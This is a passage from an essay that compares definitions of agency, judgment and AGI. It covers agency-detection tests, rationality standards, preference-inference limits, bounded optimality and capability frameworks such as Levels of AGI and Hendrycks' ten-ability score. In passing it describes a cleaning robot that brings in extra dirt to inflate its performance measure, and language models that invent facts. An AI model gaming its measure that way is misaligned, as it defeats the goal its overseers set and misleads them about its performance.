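| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The third row shows that a system can be inefficient and still be classified as an agent. The fourth row is less convincing. The only goals on the list were the four balloons, so "avoid walls" was never compared with the device rule.

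In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description scored 64.5. The agent description scored 92.1 if the goal had to stay the same, but 30.3 if it could change. An observer would therefore attribute the same movements to a device or an agent depending on whether they had allowed the goal to change. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

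A thermostat is a borderline case in this test because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". A small change in the weights could change the result.

Their example of a trained model is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which can play at a high level without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device requires listing a great many apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at the game of go", is short. The test therefore strongly favors describing the network as an agent, even though it only reacts to the current position. The test is harder to apply to a language model because it is less obvious which short goal would predict its replies. "Be helpful" and "continue the text plausibly" will sometimes predict different replies.

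### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this test. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is too short for any goal to describe more briefly. The test is also based only on what a system actually does, so it may wrongly classify a lucky accident as an agent. For example, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is very effective at reducing the flow of water.

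They propose instead that a system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would not adapt to a wider pipe.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended 75% of the time and on the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. To find out whether the mouse is an agent, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

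1. Move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. Going left now succeeds 70% of the time, so the mouse changes its rule.
2. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice, and move the cheese again. The mouse no longer has a reason to adapt. If its rule still changed, the change would not be for the sake of the consequences.
3. Restore the effect of its choice, but make the cheese independent of its position. The mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

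The trivial reward does not help the constant rule here, because the rule would still output "no" if we rewarded "yes" instead of "no".

The thermostat fails as well. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. At 18 degrees the thermostat switches it on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on indefinitely. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. Similarly, they count a model's training process as an agent because training in a different environment would usually produce a different policy, but they generally don't count the finished policy as one because it no longer changes.

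AlphaGo's network thus looks like an agent on one test but, taken by itself, generally fails the other. A definition of AGI that required agency would have to choose between the two tests or say whether the training process is part of the system.

The second test also depends on what counts as a change of policy. If a policy is the full mapping from histories to actions, then no system ever changes its policy, because whatever it learns is already part of the history. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by examining the rule for a single decision, which the mouse can revise between trials. It is less clear how to divide a conversation with a language model. If a user mentions that the "save" button now deletes files, the model may stop recommending it, although its weights haven't changed. We could describe the message as an input to a fixed rule or as information that changed the rule.

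The choice of variables also affects how many agents the method finds. Some learning systems have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in such a system if the model includes the critic's advice, but only one if it doesn't. Their proof that the method identifies agents correctly assumes that agents always choose the best available action, so it doesn't cover a beginner who adapts, but badly.

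McCarthy had already proposed a similar test for deliberate action, but he varied the machine's intentions instead of the world. An action is deliberate if the machine would have acted differently with different intentions. A thermostat arguably passes, since turning the dial changes what it does. He thought that claims about what would have happened have a definite meaning only within a simplified theory. For example, two ski instructors can agree that a pupil would have stayed upright if he had bent his knees, because they share a theory of skiing.

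*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on the criterion from *Discovering Agents*. The term concerns how a system works, not what, if anything, it experiences. The paper also observes that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. Meeting the criterion would therefore not establish that a system judges as a person does.

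### How a system selects its actions

Perhaps nobody can discover whether a thermostat really judges. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that an exact replacement for a vague everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory, but not strictly right or wrong. His criteria were similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Zoologists gave up some similarity when they stopped counting whales as fish, but gained a more useful concept. Saying that thermostats judge also departs from ordinary usage, and it is harder to see what a definition of AGI would gain from it.

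Chen compares six kinds of definition and favours those based on the ability to predict, but complains that they do not adequately explain how predictions relate to behaviour and benefit. Two systems might both forecast a 70% chance of rain, yet only one might recommend taking an umbrella, because the forecast alone does not determine the action.

*AGI as a Decision-Complete System* (Gildenston and Passell, 2026, self-published) claims that a system which chooses without declaring its selection rule still has one as a hidden variable, such as a default or a bias from training. That may be true, but "always answer no" is also a selection rule, so having a selection rule cannot be enough for judgment.

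Chen's solution is to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. The constant rule makes no predictions, so it does not qualify. But whether the umbrella was the better choice depends on how much its owner minds getting wet and how much she minds carrying it, and a weather forecast contains no information about either.

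## Requiring sound judgment, and what to do with poor judgment

A forecast lacks a standard for good outcomes, but a definition of AGI can include one by requiring sound judgment. This requirement excludes the constant rule. If one patient should have an operation and another should not, a rule that always answers "no" is wrong about the first patient. It also fails in any other field where the right answer is sometimes "yes".

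The requirement also fits ordinary usage. People praise a bank manager's judgment because most of the borrowers she approved repaid their loans, not because she reached a verdict on every application. Under a standard of quality, a doctor can get credit for declining to give a verdict outside her specialty.

### Success at goals

One standard for sound judgment is success. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook (1995), defines an ideal rational agent as one that always takes the available action it can expect to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge.

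Outside observers choose the measure of an agent's performance. The agent's own opinion is less reliable, since some agents can't give one and others, notably people, delude themselves. Observers can also choose a bad measure. If they score a cleaning robot by the amount of dirt it collects, a clever robot may bring in more dirt to clean up.

As with Legg and Hutter's $10 notes, bad luck does not count against the agent. Russell and Norvig would not call a man irrational if a door fell on him from a passing airliner while he crossed an empty street, because he could not have foreseen it. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking has no such excuse, because he could have looked first.

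This allowance for what an agent can perceive and do makes even some trivial devices rational. Russell and Norvig point out that most clocks always do the right thing. If the owner flies from California to Australia, the clock will show the wrong time, but it remains rational because it cannot perceive the journey. By the same reasoning, a device with no sensors and a single possible output, "no", is an ideal rational agent, since it can do nothing better. To exclude it, a definition has to specify what the system can perceive and do. The obvious choice for AGI is that the system receives the question and can answer either "yes" or "no". A rule that always answers "no" can then be faulted for its wrong answers.

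MIRI's phrase for general intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", requires efficiency and breadth across domains as well as success. The constant rule is efficient, because it takes almost no computation to run, and it responds in every domain, but it doesn't optimise anything. The table of expert replies does well in every domain but is extremely inefficient because of its size.

### Commitment to the world

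A system could succeed at its goals without understanding what its answers are about. Brian Cantwell Smith, a professor at the University of Toronto, thinks such a system has no judgment. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he calls what it does "reckoning", after Thomas Hobbes's maxim that reason is nothing but reckoning. A reckoning system manipulates representations, while a system with judgment is also committed to the world they represent. It distinguishes appearance from reality, defers to reality over its representations, and cares about getting things right.

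If a coffee cup in front of Smith seemed to leap two inches into the air by itself, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk or that an earthquake was under way, and would try to find his mistake. He might even have to replace the concepts he was using, because no fixed set of concepts captures everything that could matter. People leave children with adults for the same reason. A child in charge might do everything he was told and still let a catastrophe happen, because no list of instructions covers everything important.

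By this standard, the constant rule only reckons, and so does the table of expert replies, however good its answers are. Smith thinks that neural networks also only reckon, and that faster processors, more data and better algorithms will not turn them into AGI.

It is hard to say what would show Smith to be right or wrong. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022), a review of Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes his example of a computer that has been told to copy a file to a USB stick. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick because it can't distinguish "whatever is in the drive" from the particular stick that was there. A person who had looked away would make the same mistake. The difference is presumably that, once told about the swap, she would understand that her file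 was on the wrong stick and look for the right one. But a program that recorded serial numbers could be written to do that too, and Smith would then have to explain why it was still only handling descriptions.

Smith's standard also has an ethical part. The University of Toronto's notice of the book describes judgment as deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. A ruthless system that outperformed every human expert would therefore lack judgment, and a definition of AGI based on Smith's standard would exclude it. That may be reasonable for someone deciding whether to let a machine look after children, but it is inconvenient for someone worried about what powerful machines might do, who most needs a term that covers the ruthless ones.

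### Monitoring one's own thinking

The third standard concerns how a system manages its own reasoning, which psychologists call metacognition. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, define wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve. Such a problem may involve, for example, values with no common scale, possible outcomes that nobody can list, or a best answer that would take impossibly long to calculate.

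They divide these strategies into two levels. Object-level strategies deal with the problem itself and include rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst case". Metacognitive strategies are used to manage the object-level ones by finding the information they need, choosing between them when they conflict, and checking that the result makes sense. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague because he knows the patient's history better. "Trust your own judgment" and "trust people who know more" are both good rules, and she is wise because she chooses the right one for this patient.

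Johnson and colleagues suggest a bias towards inaction as one object-level strategy for AI, under which the system refuses to act if the action might cause harm. They add that metacognition needs to regulate this bias. The constant rule, which always answers "no", applies this sensible caution everywhere because nothing decides where caution is appropriate.

In the May 2025 version of their paper, Johnson and colleagues argued that AI systems were much weaker at metacognition than at object-level strategies. Language models often invented an answer when they should have admitted ignorance, and had trouble assessing their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. These claims are about the models of the time, and could be false of better models without affecting the definition of wisdom.

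Seth Herd makes a related proposal in *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”*. He complains that people now use "AGI" both for systems that pursue goals and teach themselves and for systems that merely do many things. He suggests calling the first kind "sapience". He defines understanding as actively testing what one knows. Someone who has just heard of the platypus might picture one, realise that she doesn't know how big it is, and ask. She might also notice that laying eggs is odd for an animal with fur. The same procedure works for faucets or contracts, so Herd thinks that a system capable of it could learn to understand anything, including itself.

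Some commenters on Herd's proposal doubted that a new term was necessary. One preferred to describe precisely what the people and the machines each contribute, since "AI can design cities" leaves out the work of the planners who use the AI. Herd replied that spelling this out every time is cumbersome, and that he was concerned with what future systems would do.

### Poor judgment and no judgment

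A strict standard of quality excludes people. MIRI notes that individual humans are terrible or mediocre at most tasks, and doubts that any one person could pass the professional exams for a long list of important jobs, at least without a lifetime of training. A strict standard also excludes every beginner, and probably the woman who trusts swindlers and bets the rent money.

Lowering the standard can let bad rules back in. Suppose 100 patients ask whether they should have an operation, and only 10 should. A trainee doctor examines them all and makes many mistakes. The last row of the table shows a doctor who always gives the opposite answer to the trainee's.

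| | Right about the 10 who need it | Right about the 90 who don't | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Trainee | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Reversed trainee | 2 | 28 | 30 |

With a pass mark of 80, the constant rule passes and the trainee fails. With a pass mark of 60, both pass. There is no pass mark at which only the trainee passes. Giving worse mistakes more weight would help. If missing a necessary operation counts 20 times as much as recommending an unnecessary one, the constant rule's mistakes add up to 200 and the trainee's to 68. But the ranking then depends on who decides how bad each mistake is.

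Unlike the constant rule, the trainee has some sensitivity to the patients. The trainee recommends the operation to 80% of those who need it and 31% of those who don't, while the rule recommends it to nobody. This suggests that a system lacks judgment if its answers don't depend on the facts that matter to the question, and has poor judgment if they do depend on those facts, but often in the wrong way. People blur this distinction when they say that someone who trusts swindlers "has no judgment". She is probably responding to a friendly manner and a plausible story, which are weak evidence of honesty. Judgment requires sensitivity to relevant facts, but sensitivity isn't enough for general intelligence, since a thermostat is sensitive to the temperature.

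We cannot draw this distinction by measuring success at goals alone, because that puts every system on one scale. The trainee may rank below a rule that involves no judgment, and a clock may get a perfect score.

Smith's standard should distinguish poor judgment from a lack of judgment, because he treats reckoning and judgment as different in kind. But in a passage that Keer quotes, he explains judgment as what we say people lack when they don't fully consider the consequences or fail to uphold principles of justice. The woman who bets the rent money lacks judgment in that sense, though she would be as suspicious of a leaping coffee cup as Smith is. He uses the word for both a basic capacity, which she has, and an excellence, which she doesn't. Keer found the idea hard to pin down for a similar reason, since parts of it seem to describe a specific mechanism and other parts something closer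 to wisdom or virtue. A definition of AGI that borrowed the term would have to require only the capacity, because requiring the excellence would exclude a great many people.

Metacognition is the best criterion for telling a lack of judgment from poor judgment. A system that never checks or chooses between its strategies lacks judgment, while one that checks them and still chooses badly has poor judgment. However, a program could apply a constant rule to the checking itself, with a module that approves every answer, and it would then have metacognition in name only. The module's approval has to depend on whether the answer makes sense, and observers may not be able to tell this from the answers alone. Johnson and colleagues want tests of wisdom to assess the reasoning as well as the outcome, because an answer can please a judge for the wrong reasons.

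### Bad planning or unusual goals

The reversed trainee raises a harder problem. He is as sensitive to his patients' condition as the trainee is, but he usually recommends the operation to the wrong patients. He may be badly confused about medicine, which would be poor judgment, or he may understand it fairly well and want to harm people, which would not.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which measures how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), and must infer *p* and *R* from it.

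Suppose that a swindler asks a woman for her rent money, and she pays. Three simple pairs of planner and reward explain her choice equally well:

| Reading | Reward for paying | Reward for keeping the money | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Pays |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Pays, whatever the rewards are | Pays |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Pays |

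On the rational reading, which uses the trivial reward for doing whatever one does, she wanted to give her money away and did so perfectly. On the indifferent reading, she wanted nothing. On the anti-rational reading, she wanted to avoid paying and did the worst possible thing. Most of us would prefer a fourth reading, on which she wanted to keep her money and believed the swindler's promise to double it. That reading also predicts that she pays.

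Watching her for longer does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows her whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, and all three readings still fit it. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

Occam's razor would pick the simplest of these explanations, but the paper's main result is that this doesn't work here. The argument has three steps, with simplicity measured by the length of the shortest program:

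1. Any planner and reward that produce the policy also provide a short way to compute it, which is to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A programmer can construct each of the three readings in the table from the policy by adding a few lines of code. They are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. A sensible reading has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to say how large this effect is for her, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is information that the policy does not contain, so the sensible reading is longer.

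The first two steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann call the third a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. Even without it, they can show that we can't use simplicity to tell a person's real goals from their exact opposites. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the description gets hardly any longer.

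People nevertheless judge each other's rationality all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which we could not have learned from behaviour alone. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational.

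Looking inside the system may help. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, so it seems to want money. Another estimates her chance from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is *below* one half, so it seems to want Bob to win, perhaps because Alice hopes to seduce him. Both programs call here, but anyone who reads the code can tell them apart. This assumes that the variables mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

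A definition of AGI can avoid much of this difficulty by fixing the goal from outside, as Russell and Norvig do. Examiners who have decided that patients should get the operations they need can mark the reversed trainee down without asking what he wants. But they can't tell whether a system that fails a task is unable or unwilling to do it, so their score measures judgment only if the system was trying to do well by their standard.

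### Soundness with limited resources

Some judgment that looks poor may be as good as anyone could manage in the circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced that term as part of his case against economists' assumption of perfect rationality. He wanted a standard suited to the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms actually have. An essay on Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of a car's path, which is a good decision only if it is made within a few seconds. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the idea to software, suggesting that an agent behaves correctly if it makes reasonable decisions given what it knows and can do.

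This standard is more lenient towards the woman who paid the swindler. If she had a minute to decide and nobody to ask, believing him may have been reasonable. If she had a week and never made a phone call, it was poor judgment, for the same reason that it is irrational to cross a busy road without looking. Johnson and colleagues suggest that many human biases may be side effects of using scarce mental resources sparingly. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that many biases could in theory be described as the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. But they think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they reject the assumption it requires, that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

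The most exact version comes from Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They observe that a chess program could be rational in the sense that it always finds the right move eventually, yet take 10^50 times too long to find it. Their alternative is to ask for the best program that a given machine can run:

*l*_opt = the program *l*, among all those that machine *M* can run, with the highest value of *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**).

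Here **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and *V* is the average score the program earns in them on that machine, including any penalty for being slow. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) explains that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group, must do at least as well as all the rest. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is therefore always met by some program.

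An example in Russell and Subramanian's paper also shows a drawback of requiring sound judgment. A machine can choose among three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is 8 seconds, the best program runs the slowest procedure. If it is 4 seconds, only the fastest finishes in time. If it is 1 second, none of them does, and the best program does nothing. Now suppose the machine outputs "no" whenever it has not finished. With a deadline of 1 second, always answering "no" is the best policy available to it, so its judgment counts as perfectly sound.

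Making soundness relative to resources therefore lets back in the rule that the standard of quality was meant to exclude. It also means that a program can't be sound or unsound by itself. The 2-second procedure is the best choice with a deadline of 4 seconds and a poor one with a deadline of 8, although it gives the same answers in both cases. Two people could agree about everything a system does and still disagree about its judgment, because one thinks it should have had more time.

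For most real systems, bounded optimality is also too strict. It demands the best program that a machine can run, and nobody knows what that is even for chess on an old personal computer. A beginner has almost certainly not found it. Russell and Subramanian offer a weaker condition, which a program meets if it would match every rival after its own machine became faster or larger by some constant factor. A system that thinks slowly can meet this condition, provided that the factor isn't enormous, but a beginner who has misunderstood the rules would still fail it even with extra speed.

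Simon's own approach lets an agent stop thinking once it finds an option that meets a preset "aspiration level". This is lenient enough to include people and beginners, but if the aspiration level is low enough, it also includes a constant rule that answers "no" to every question. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed "minimal rationality", which sets a lower limit on the reasoning ability of anything that counts as rational. Such a limit would exclude the constant rule whatever its deadline, but somebody has to choose the limit.

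## Setting the bar with human test scores

Human performance is an obvious source for such a limit. If people are the standard example of general intelligence, a definition can require a machine to do as well as they do, without anyone working out in the abstract how good a decision must be. But people differ, so someone still has to choose which people and which tests to use.

### Levels of AGI

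In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed a framework for Google DeepMind. One of the definitions came from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who held that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could do so many things. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth is crucial, but thought it was not enough if a model writes code or does mathematics unreliably. They therefore rate performance and generality separately.

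| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator software | Online crowd workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
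| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues thought the language models of September 2023 were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only Emerging for most others, such as mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the models as Emerging AGI.

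The percentiles include only adults who have the skill being tested. For written English, the comparison is with people who are literate and fluent in it. Otherwise a system could rank high by beating people who never learned the skill. If one adult in ten could read Arabic, a program that read it badly would still do better than 90% of adults.

Morris and colleagues judge systems by their capabilities, not the processes behind them, so an AGI need not be conscious, or think or understand the way people do. They agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and they focus on what it can do because that is easier to measure and matters more for its effects. They add that measuring processes may become practical as researchers get better at studying the insides of trained models. Under their definition, a system must be able to do the tasks but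 need not be deployed, since law or public opinion might prevent deployment.

This framework assigns a low level to a system with poor judgment. A medical program that made as many mistakes as the trainee doctor might be rated Emerging.

Comparing an AI with people doesn't by itself exclude the constant rule. The rule that gave the answer "no" for all 100 patients was right 90 times, so if half of all qualified doctors scored below 90, it would be Competent at that task. It fails as a general system because it can't produce an essay, a translation or a computer program. The scale also has no level for an AI that does worse than an unskilled human. The constant rule and the beginner that loses its first hundred games both do worse than that, so the framework can't distinguish the beginner's poor judgment from the rule's lack of any.

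Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must pass, or whether some are compulsory. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent despite having gaps in their abilities.

### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) provide many of the missing details. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". To test for this, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built over a century by analysing which test results tend to go together. They select ten abilities and weight each at 10%, so that a total of 100% means AGI.

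The table shows their scores for two OpenAI models, and scores for a system invented here for comparison.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 5 |
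| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total (%)** | **27** | **57** | **57** |

In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also relies on the original scores. Because the scores cover only those two models, they are weak evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

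Each ability is divided into smaller tasks that can earn partial credit, so poor judgment lowers the score without reducing it to zero. For example, induction (working out a rule from cases) is worth 4 of the 10 points for reasoning, and GPT-5 earned 2 of them. Memory retrieval includes 4 points for not making things up. A sample question asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that there was no such campaign. Both models earned none of these 4 points because they frequently invented facts.

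The constant rule can get individual questions right here too. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and carries it to the till. The question asks whether she is likely to know about the mould, and the answer is "no". Hendrycks and colleagues guard against such accidents by treating their examples as illustrations, so answering them all correctly doesn't prove that a system can do the task.

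### Two systems with the same total

GPT-5 and the invented system both score 57%, but they would be useful for different things. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics, but someone who explained a project to it one day would have to explain it again the next. The invented system would remember about half of the explanation and make more mistakes in mathematics.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that averaging lets strengths hide a missing ability. He replaces the average with a family of means, in which *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages of full marks:

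*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. It becomes the geometric mean at 0 and the harmonic mean at −1, and far below that it approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati's measure is the average of *M*ₚ as *p* goes from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 falls to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%, while the invented system would stay at about 57% because its scores are nearly equal. (Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, one point more than the scores in the table add up to.)

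Fourati's figures depend partly on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, so its true geometric mean is also zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and reports 16%. If he had made that number a thousand times smaller, the result would have been about half as large. He also argues that his totals are closer than the averages to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests, but he compares only a few numbers.

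Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They point out that a system could score 90% even if it had a kind of amnesia, with no long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

The criticism also affects only systems that score below 100%. A system reaches 100% only if it gets full marks for every ability, whatever the weights and whichever of Fourati's means is used. People who disagree about the weights can therefore agree about which systems are AGI. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) puts it, the definition requires parity with the well-educated adult across the whole profile, so neither model passes. But the weights matter to anyone who uses the rise from 27% to 57% to predict when a system will reach 100%, or who would accept a lower pass mark.

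With equal weights, a model's score also depends on how one divides the mind into abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing memories and retrieving them as two abilities. An earlier list of 16 broad abilities by Kevin McGrew, one of their co-authors, counted them as one, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. If we merge them and weight the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 rises from 57% to 61% and GPT-4 from 27% to 28%. McGrew's list also included smell, touch and physical coordination, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. They say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth and that other weights could be reasonable.

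### A small program that passed IQ tests

A more basic objection is that human tests may not measure intelligence in machines. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe a program of about 960 lines written in Perl. It searches a question for keywords to identify its type, then applies a fixed method. If the question asks for the next number in a sequence, the program checks a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by the same number each time. If it asks for letters that finish one word and begin another, the program tries everything in a word list. It has no method for most of the other common types, including grids of numbers, compass directions and "odd one out".

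It nevertheless averaged 96.27 on twelve tests, where the average person is supposed to score about 100. It scored above 100 on eight of them, with a high of 112.5, but its three lowest scores were 84, 60 and 59. It did well on tests that emphasised mathematics and patterns, and badly on tests of general knowledge and language. Sanghi and Dowe observe that the reverse is often true of people.

The program had some help. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions in a form it could read, for example by changing "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt". It couldn't process pictures, so for a picture question with *n* possible answers they gave it 1/*n* of a mark, which is what guessing would earn on average. They thought a better version could read more of the questions unaided.

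The result did not become widely known. In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged others to write a program that could do well on IQ tests, and doubted that anyone would try soon. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012) replied that such a program already existed and was far smaller than Deep Blue.

The Perl program's score probably doesn't show that it was about as intelligent as an average person, because the tests rely on the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A psychologist can therefore use a few number puzzles to learn something about a person's other skills, such as following an argument or learning a new job. The program could continue a number sequence only because its programmers had written a method for number sequences, so we can't infer from its score what else it could do. Melanie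 Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in Scientific American that an AI system with a good score on the bar exam can't necessarily do what a person with that score could do.

### Whether a broader set of tests is enough

The Perl program would score very low on the ten abilities, since it can't hear, see, write a paragraph or remember what happened the day before. But a developer could combine many specialist programs, one for each task on the list, as in MIRI's "Kludge AI". A broad set of tests makes this harder but not impossible.

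Sanghi and Dowe blamed the format of IQ tests. An examiner only reads out questions with known answers, whereas in Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, the questioner can build on what the machine has just said. Both human-based definitions try to restore some of this freedom. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed list of questions, so graders can write new ones, and they recommend rephrasing questions to catch models that have trained on the test. Rephrasing would have defeated the Perl program, which could fail after a small change in wording. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. If testers keep looking and find only very unusual failures, they can treat the system as general for practical purposes.

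Because of this freedom, different graders could give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment was reasonable.

No test can include every task, so a claim about generality always involves some inference from tested tasks to untested ones. That inference may be partly justified for AI systems, because Hendrycks and colleagues cite research which found that many AI capabilities rise together with the computing power used in training. But GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage, so strength in one ability is not a reliable sign of strength in the others.

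### Google DeepMind's newer framework

Google DeepMind has since published a more detailed scheme. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, whose co-authors include Morris and Legg, complain that existing tests, including those of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They list ten faculties of their own:

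- perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning and memory;
- reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response;
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others.

Researchers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a large sample of people, under the same conditions. The questions would be private so that developers couldn't train on them, and an independent party would check the results. This would produce a profile showing the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, without an overall score that one strength could inflate. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. Burnell and colleagues also describe stronger profiles, with every faculty above the median or at the 99th percentile.

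The scheme hasn't been carried out yet. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems because several faculties, including metacognition and learning, still lack good private tests.

Burnell and colleagues disagree with *A Definition of AGI* about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a model looking up a fact on the internet as a "capability contortion", in which one ability covers for the lack of another. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and outsiders may be unable to separate them. They would give the people in the sample the same tools, and they admit that a history question would then measure skill at searching instead of memory.

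Excluding tools isn't straightforward either. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering is arguably using its writing ability to make up for weak reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that could do this.

Burnell and colleagues also separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. They count willingness to take risks as a tendency, so they leave it out of the ten faculties. The woman who bets the rent money might therefore have an ordinary profile. If she understands the odds, her profile would not show what most people would call poor judgment.

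### Which people to compare with

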